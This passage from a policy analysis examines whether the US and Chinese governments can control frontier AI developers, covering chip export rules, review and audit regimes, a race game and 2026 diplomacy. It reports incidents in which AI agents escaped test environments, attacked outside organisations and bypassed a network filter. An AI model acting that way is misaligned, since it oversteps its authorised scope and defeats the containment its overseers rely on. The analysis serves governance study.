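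The first effects appeared within days. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could give the United States about six months of lead, but only if the Commerce Department enforces it.

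The rule is meant to keep American computing power from China. It bears on premise 3 because, if it works, it will also bring Chinese training runs back to Chinese territory, where Beijing can inspect them. Washington may then learn less about those runs, because American suppliers can ask a data centre in Malaysia who its customers are but have no such access to a cluster of Huawei chips in China.

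### American data centres in the Gulf

American companies are also placing computing power abroad, with their government's support. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42, among others, announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI trains a model there, American law still applies to OpenAI, and the American government can control the supply of new chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for shipments to the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

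The Emirati government, however, controls the territory, so it can cut off the electricity or refuse to let an American inspector in. The American and Emirati governments therefore share control over a run in Abu Dhabi. The data centre may also need protection from other states. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may take more interest in such sites.

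Such projects also lower M in the decision rule. A developer that wants to leave the United States today would have to find land, electricity and tens of thousands of chips. A developer that already had a large data centre in the Gulf would have much less to move. The US government could still withhold replacement chips and software support, but the chips already there would keep working for years.

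### How far host states can reach

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that a developer gains nothing by leaving if its old host state can still punish it. Host states have three main ways to punish developers that leave, and how well each works depends on the kind of move.

The threat of losing market access deters companies that want to sell to the host state's customers. It does little against a developer with enough customers elsewhere or with funding from a foreign government. A ban may also come too late, since an AI agent can escape its developer's control during internal tests, before the product is released.

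Investment review lets a state intervene when a company changes hands, and Beijing used it successfully against the Manus sale. But a developer that moves abroad with money from foreign investors and sells nothing may never give the state a transaction to review.

Chip export rules reach furthest beyond national borders, because every frontier developer needs more chips. The United States applies its rules to some chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule keeps this worldwide scope for advanced computing chips. An American developer that moved to a third country to avoid a safety law would still need chips that the United States could withhold. China has no comparable power over developers that leave, since they can generally do without Chinese chips.

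Washington needs other states' help to use this power, including Taiwan, which makes chips, and the countries that host data centres. American officials cannot search a data centre in Malaysia unless the Malaysian government agrees. Malaysia has announced that data centres must disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would help to find hidden clusters. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

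Not all of these countries gain by helping the United States. Garcia Herrero (2026) explains in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia. Local data centres would therefore lose some of their best customers under strict enforcement, and governments in the region might formally comply but make few checks. American control over relocation thus already depends on third states, which counts against the strongest version of the argument for national control, in which each government only has to regulate its own developers. This dependence does not show that the world needs a supranational authority, since the United States has so far obtained this help through agreements and threats.

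The United States can also bargain away its power. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips were still unresolved when Trump and Xi met in November 2026, and that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Every such bargain may lower p in the decision rule, because developers learn from it that a punishment may not last.

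### If China builds its own chips

Chip export rules work only while developers have no good alternative. The Institute for Progress forecasts that about 65 percent of the computing power available to China at the end of 2027 will still come from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Huawei has moved the release of a new training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, but a shortage of fast memory limits how many chips China can make. Analysts told VOA that Huawei's systems might partly fill the gap by 2027, but they expected Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term.

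American chip rules will therefore probably remain effective for the next two years if Washington enforces them. The forecasts offer little guidance beyond that. The rules give Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips sooner. Alibaba and Tencent responded to the November rule by saying they would rely more on Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

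If China eventually makes enough good chips for itself, the United States will lose much of its power over Chinese training runs. Premise 3 could hold even then, because Beijing would still control developers on its own territory. Exports would be a greater problem for the premise. Once a third state can buy advanced chips from either country, a developer that has moved there to escape one country's safety rules can seek chips from the other. Neither government could then stop such a developer by withholding chips unless the other agreed to withhold them too.

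## How strong control is in the two states today

Premise 4 is that the US and Chinese governments have the means and the will to control their developers. Neither government has a settled system for governing frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the planned talks between them. In both countries, the officials who know most about testing frontier models often cannot give orders to developers, and the officials who can give orders often cannot test the models. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap. This gap matters because Leveson's four conditions have to work together. An official who sees a danger but has no power over the developer must first persuade another office to act, which takes time.

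### American review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal measure on frontier models. As the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out, it provides for a review in three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, decides this with the help of a classified test of hacking ability.
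2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance for developing or releasing a model. If the government's testers found something alarming on the 29th day, they could warn the developer, but the order would give them no power to stop the release. Models also qualify for review based only on their hacking ability, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet the definition.

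Outsiders cannot judge how well the review works. Officials finalised the details in early August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish them. The government has good reason to keep the test secret, because a published threshold could reveal what it knows about attack and defence. That reason applies less to the procedure, which the order doesn't classify, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

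The US government's best testers of frontier models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, but it can only make recommendations. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order.

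The Energy Department offers a better example. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The government already employed people who understood these weapons, and Anthropic was willing to cooperate. The government has less expertise in dangers such as loss of control.

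The US government can still act forcefully. Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department demanded an export licence, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. The government had more power than the order suggests, but that power came from export law. Export rules can restrict who has access to a finished model, but they are of little use against a dangerous training run in California that involves no foreigners.

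### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence" (the administration's new name for AI). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

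The Accord covers more than the executive order. It includes biological and chemical dangers and applies from training onwards, whereas the order's review takes place shortly before release. But signing was voluntary, and Trump has described the arrangement as "self-policing". A company hires its own auditor, and the Accord contains no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. It says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

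The companies also have several months to put the accord into practice, and one could go three months without an auditor and still be on schedule. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

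A few days after the signing, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted in October that nothing published by then gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. The Force has since told developers to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Few companies would ignore such a warning from the head of American intelligence, but there is no published deadline for reports or fine for missing it, as there could be under a statute.

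The Force also has two goals that may conflict. It must write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around February 2027, and Trump's announcement tasked it with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026)).

### What American law requires

The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from US states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these state laws share the same core requirements: a developer must write a safety framework, assess whether its models have dangerous capabilities, take measures to reduce the risks, and publish the framework, though it may remove sensitive parts. The laws differ more on who checks compliance.

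| Measure | Binding? | From when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Details settled in August 2026 | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord | No | Signed September 2026, first deadlines at the end of December | An auditor hired by the company |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 | The state receives incident reports; outside audits are optional |
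| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 | The state receives incident reports within 72 hours; outside audits are optional |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes | Approved in 2026 | An outside auditor, whom the developer must use |

Drafts of the California and New York laws required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the governors signed. Apart from incidents, the two state governments therefore learn mainly what developers choose to write down. Dutch regulators had the same weakness when they relied on Shell's paperwork at Moerdijk. California has begun to address it with laws signed in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

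The state laws also do not give a government the power to take over in an emergency. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. These bills define catastrophic risk by very large harms, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from an AI agent breaking into one company's computers falls far below those thresholds, even if the break-in is a serious warning.

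The federal government may still override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill. A committee of the state's lower house had approved the bill without dissent, but it then died in the state senate.

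The main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stay in force. At the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

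A federal law could strengthen control if it gave inspectors access to every frontier developer, because a company could not escape it by moving from Illinois to Texas. But a weak federal law that cancelled the Illinois audits would leave developers less closely observed than they are now.

Federal agencies can also investigate AI companies under general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters in September. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, so it may find things that voluntary reviews miss. The Justice Department announced a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. But investigators and prosecutors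 usually act after something has gone wrong. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is responsible both for investigating these companies and for helping to keep them ahead.

### Registration and testing in China

Chinese developers face compulsory national rules of a kind the United States lacks. Sheehan describes mandatory registration and testing of models, supported by technical standards that experts from companies, universities and the government write together. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content, runs the filing system and requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments. Filing is the main form of clearance for generative AI services, so the CAC can keep a product off the Chinese market.

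The system can also change products that are already popular. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents as the deadline approached. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content, and safeguards for agents that act on a user's behalf are beginning to appear.

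Sheehan explains that China's early AI regulations aimed to keep AI from disrupting the government's control of information. They were not designed for catastrophic risks, so a chatbot could give acceptable answers on politics and still help someone make a pathogen. The filing system also covers services, so it may not apply to an experimental model that a company runs only in its own laboratory, where the most capable models first appear.

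China has official guidance on the most serious dangers. In September 2025 its national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a more technical framework that July with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Several institutes can test models, but Asia Society concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

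Responsibility in China is divided among the CAC, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the security ministries and others. Asia Society sees this as a familiar pattern in China, where many institutions claim an issue that touches many priorities and none is clearly in charge. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the body foreigners most often compare with CAISI, is a network of institutions and does no testing itself. Chinese testers also seem to work less closely with developers than CAISI's do.

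China has an advantage in passing warnings upwards, because the party commission above the CAC includes Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. A warning from the CAC could therefore reach the top leadership quickly. Beijing has also shown that it can act against companies, for instance by undoing the sale of Manus. But the quick route to the leadership helps only if somebody has run a test that can detect the danger.

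### Who noticed the 2026 testing incidents

Several incidents in 2026 tested how well governments could observe frontier developers. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

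Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest of these evaluations was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within days, according to the Press Trust of India.

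In these accounts, no government agency discovered the problem or ordered a stop. Politicians reacted later. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, and the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports in October. The 30-day review could not have caught these incidents even if every developer had taken part, because the agents got out while the companies were still training or testing them.

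This evidence is partly reassuring, because the companies told the public and OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the largest attack. But nobody can tell how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported. The evidence is also a weak basis for comparison with China, because all three accounts came from American companies, which may only mean that they disclose more.

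The companies also decided for themselves when to pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

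These losses suggest that the companies took the danger seriously. They also show that a leading developer can stop a large part of its work for weeks and survive, which weakens the objection that a government could never order a pause. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and none needed a regulator's approval to resume. A longer pause by all the leading developers would be harder to arrange privately. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under competition law for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A legal duty to pause would not depend on an agreement between rivals.

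### Weak control and control that cannot become strong

Control of frontier developers is therefore weak in both states at present, and premise 4 is false as a description of 2026. This defeats the claim that national control is already enough. It does not defeat a more careful claim:

If both states controlled their developers strongly, the world would need nothing above them.

A person can accept that control is weak today and still believe that strong control in both states would be enough to govern frontier AI. To show that this claim is a poor guide to policy, critics would have to show that at least one of the two states could never achieve strong control.

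Both states already have some control over AI and could strengthen it. China built its system of registration and testing in about four years without dramatically slowing innovation, in Sheehan's judgement, and could add tests for catastrophic capabilities. The United States already tests some models for nuclear dangers and has used export law to stop others. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, although it would also override state laws. Governments have often built strong regulators late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission came decades after the first reactors, and new financial regulators followed the 2008 crisis.

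American politics may also have become more favourable to regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to oversee how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require more incident reporting, as well as audits where AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement. Some Republicans also support compulsory rules (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

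A more serious doubt is whether either government knows enough to control frontier AI. If even the leading scientists do not know how to keep much more capable systems safe, a government with unlimited legal power could still stop every training run above some size. But it would not understand the systems well enough to tell which runs were safe to permit. Strong control would then mean a broad ban, at least until research caught up, and neither government has shown any wish to impose one. Premise 5 concerns whether rivalry would make them even less willing.

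Advocates of an international authority sometimes cite weak national control as evidence that one is needed. Defenders of national control can reply that an international body would also be weak, because it would rely on the same states. Its inspectors would need visas, access to data centres and the cooperation of companies, all of which depend on national law. If the United States cannot make OpenAI show its training records to an American official, a foreign inspector is unlikely to see them. A government that refuses to bind its own companies also has little reason to join a body that would bind both the companies and itself.

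This reply is convincing when a government lacks the means to control its developers, but less so when it lacks the will. No inspectorate can replace a missing national law, so governments need better control at home whichever level of governance one prefers. But a government may refuse to restrict its developers only because it fears that the other government will not do the same, and an outside check on both could remove that fear. Some governments may also have good laws and prefer not to use them, which outsiders can correct more easily than national officials can.

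Neither state meets all four conditions. China has stronger powers over products that reach the public, while the United States has better access to technical expertise on the most serious dangers.

| Condition | United States | China | What would strengthen control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mixed: federal policy pursues security and a lead over rivals together | Mixed: rules began with control of information, and guidance on catastrophic risk came later | A law that puts the prevention of specified grave losses first |
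| Power to act | Partial: export law can restrict models, but no general federal power exists to block a release | Strong over public services, less clear over experiments inside companies | Authority to stop a training run or a release, and to approve a restart |
| Adequate model of the process | Good experts at CAISI and the Energy Department, but the federal threshold covers only hacking | Capable institutes, but no clearly empowered evaluator | One responsible evaluator for each grave danger, with steady funding |
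| Observation | Mostly voluntary, with binding reports in some states | Compulsory filing and testing of services, but less contact with developers' own testing | Inspectors inside companies, and incident reports with deadlines and penalties |

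## The race between the two controllers

Premise 5 is that rivalry does not push either state to relax its controls. A small game shows when it would.

### A game with invented numbers

Suppose that the United States and China each choose strict or lax control over their developers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- A lead in AI is worth 10 points to the state that has it and nothing to the other. If both choose the same level of control, neither leads and each gets 5.
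- A strict state adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a lax state adds 6.
- A catastrophe costs each state L points, whichever of them caused it.

Let L be 100. If both states are strict, the chance of a catastrophe is 4 percent, so each expects 5 − 4 = 1. If one relaxes, the chance rises to 8 percent, so the lax state expects 10 − 8 = 2 and the strict state expects 0 − 8 = −8. If both relax, the chance is 12 percent, so each expects 5 − 12 = −7.

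| Payoffs (US, China) | China strict | China lax |
|---|---|---|
| US strict | 1, 1 | −8, 2 |
| US lax | 2, −8 | −7, −7 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by being lax, whether China is strict or lax. It gets 2 instead of 1 if China is strict, and −7 instead of −8 if China is lax. China is in the same position, so both are lax and get −7 each, although they would get 1 each if both were strict.

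Relaxing always gains a state 5 points of advantage, either from 5 to 10 or from 0 to 5, and it always adds 4 percentage points of risk. It therefore pays exactly when

5 > 0.04L, or L < 125.

When L is above 125, each state stays strict on its own. At L = 200, for example, relaxing would gain a state 5 points and lose it 8. Below 125, both states relax, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed strict, however small L is. This is because the lead is worth 10 points in total whoever gets it, and relaxing only adds risk.

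Self-interest is enough only if both governments believe the loss is large, because each acts on its own estimate. Suppose Washington thinks the loss, L, is 80 and Beijing thinks it is 200. Washington relaxes, but Beijing stays strict because, by its own estimate, it expects −16 from staying strict and −19 from relaxing too.

The threshold of 125 also depends on the advantage G that a state gains by relaxing its rules and the risk r that relaxing adds. Relaxing is worthwhile if the state believes the loss L is below G/r. If a government thinks a lead is worth ten times as much, the threshold rises to 1,250. If officials think that lax rules add only 1 percentage point of risk, the threshold is 500. If a safety measure reduces a state's advantage by only half a point, the threshold for dropping it is 12.5.

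The game changes if falling behind is itself a disaster, so that the trailing state loses 10 points instead of getting nothing. Relaxing still gains 5 points if the other state is strict, but it gains 15 if the other is lax, so the two thresholds for L are 125 and 375. Between them, each state prefers to match what it expects the other to do. At L = 200, each state gets −3 if both are strict and −19 if both are lax. Two governments in this position need only convince each other that they will be strict, and talks might do that. In the first game, talks alone would fail because each state would relax even if it were certain that the other was strict.

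### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams, which can stand for companies or states. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

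A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

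s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if µ is at least en. At this level no team can do better by changing its own safety alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams and more enmity both make it less safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for a few cases:

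| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, which counts in favour of having only two host states. But more teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

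Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. If everyone knows, the leader takes less care over safety when its lead is small. Its safety in this case equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. However, the last row of the table shows that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

This is not an argument against talks between Washington and Beijing, because the information in the model is about capability. A warning that an AI model has escaped its test environment is mainly information about danger, and may raise the other side's estimate of L. Capability can hardly be kept secret anyway, since public tests already show roughly how far apart the leading AI models are.

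The formula for the leader also supports an American argument that a state with a long lead can be careful and still stay ahead. But open models are only months behind closed ones, so the United States may not have a long enough lead. It would also have to use its lead to be careful. In the model of the race, the leader does this because the teams know the risk exactly and want to avoid it, but a real government may treat a long lead as a reason to go faster.

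Unlike in the payoff game, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, whereas either host state can cause one, and the developer in second place may be the more careless. The model also leaves out governments that regulate teams. The United States has several frontier developers racing one another, and a national law binding all of them could slow that part of the race without China's help.

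### Calls to slow down, and the answers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

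The game predicts this split between the steps. A company loses little of its lead by letting evaluators in, so it can do this by itself. It loses a good deal by slowing down unless its rivals slow down too. A company near the front also gains if everyone keeps their present positions, which makes the call weaker evidence of danger. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for each other, so rivalry does not always prevent a pause.

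President Trump responded within two days by rejecting guardrails on AI, and on 26 September the Associated Press quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, says he was reluctant to add guardrails at that time because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Like his warnings about international rules, this counts against premise 5.

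He sounded different in November, after meeting Xi. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In the game's terms, he now accepts that L is above zero but still thinks that G is very large. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that growing technology outages in the United States had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the outages changed his mind, a government's estimate of the loss can rise quickly after an accident, but too late to prevent that accident.

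Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, has kept to the older position. "We must stay ahead," he said on 20 November. He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence against them was for American developers to stay at the frontier. An official who reasons this way will see a delay at home as dangerous in itself, which brings the game closer to the version in which the trailing state loses 10 points.

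Chinese leaders talk more about control, but they do not offer to slow down either. In the summer, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says that the two countries have the capability and responsibility to develop and govern AI well together, and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". A government that expects to remain second has an interest in rules that bind the country ahead of it. Wang may be sincere, but his words alone don't show what Beijing would do if it were ahead.

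### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a formal dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May, the South China Morning Post reported. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first exchange took place shortly before Xi came to Washington in September.

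After the Washington summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House added that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson still called the talks an inter-governmental dialogue on AI, as the title of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) shows.

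The announcement left out details the channel needs to be useful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. If AI agents from an American developer broke into a Chinese company, Washington might call this a company's problem and report nothing, while Beijing might take it for an attack.

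The channel was still not operating in mid-November. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relays Reuters, the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may work on a weekday for two officials who know each other, such as Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, but an escaped agent could do a lot of damage in the time it takes to reach the right official.

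Bessent had expected the two sides to use the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and to advance the dialogue, including the direct channel for alerts. Afterwards, the two governments described different results.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for coordination and human control of AI, but it mentions no military agreement or joint guardrails. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI.

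The more specific claims came from Americans the next day. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only a "major military operation". The narrower wording would exclude a small drone strike. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

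Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU reports that there were no details on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Matter | American account | Chinese account | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Announced in September | Confirmed in May and September | Talks, with no promised conduct |
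| Incident channel | Announced in September | Confirmed in September | Not yet operating in mid-November |
| AI under human control | Bessent named it as an aim for Shenzhen | Xi called for it in Shenzhen | A shared aim |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent reported an agreement | Missing from Xinhua's account | No published explanation of how it would work |
| Joint guardrails | Trump reported an agreement | Missing from Xinhua's account | No published details |

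The American account may be accurate even though Beijing's omits the promise, because governments often leave things out of their accounts of a meeting and Beijing may have been waiting for a written text. But nobody could hold China to a promise that only American officials have described. Even if both sides confirmed the military agreement, it would concern the use of AI in war and would do little about premise 5. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition.

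The two governments may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. RIA Novosti reported on 5 December that Trump says Xi will attend (*Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Patrick reported in July that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). The summit may therefore do more for talks between the two governments than for discussions that include other countries.

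So far the United States and China have only partly reached the ladder's second rung, a dialogue with an incident channel. The reassurance this provides can be enough to counter the race if each state would stay strict as long as the other did, but not if each would relax its controls regardless.

### Can self-interest keep both strict?

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" relies on each state protecting itself whatever the other does. In the game, this works when L is above 125, and for measures that require little sacrifice, it works at much lower values of L.

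Some controls don't set a country back in the race at all. A developer that protects its model weights against theft also protects its lead, so even a government that thinks only about the race should require this. Alarms for agents that leave their test environment and background checks on staff who can copy the weights would set a country back very little. A six-month delay before each release or a halt to large training runs would set it back the most. Rivalry therefore most threatens these last two controls, which governments would need if the others failed.

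Better safety research can reduce what a state gives up by requiring a safety measure, for example by shortening a test from six months to a week. This is the strongest part of the case for parallel safety, because either government can fund the research without the other's permission. The research may also reveal that a danger is greater than officials thought. But there is no guarantee that it will produce a quick and reliable test before the first model that needs one.

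A government has less self-interested reason to be careful when the likely victims are abroad, because it counts a smaller L. It may relax its controls even when the total loss to the world is enormous.

The events of 2026 partly support this reply. China already requires tests and has drafted export controls on powerful models, and the United States has used export law to stop two models. Both governments acted in their own interest. But Trump's stated reason for refusing guardrails in September shows that at least one of them did not think the loss was large enough to justify more burdensome controls.

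### Deterrence by sabotage

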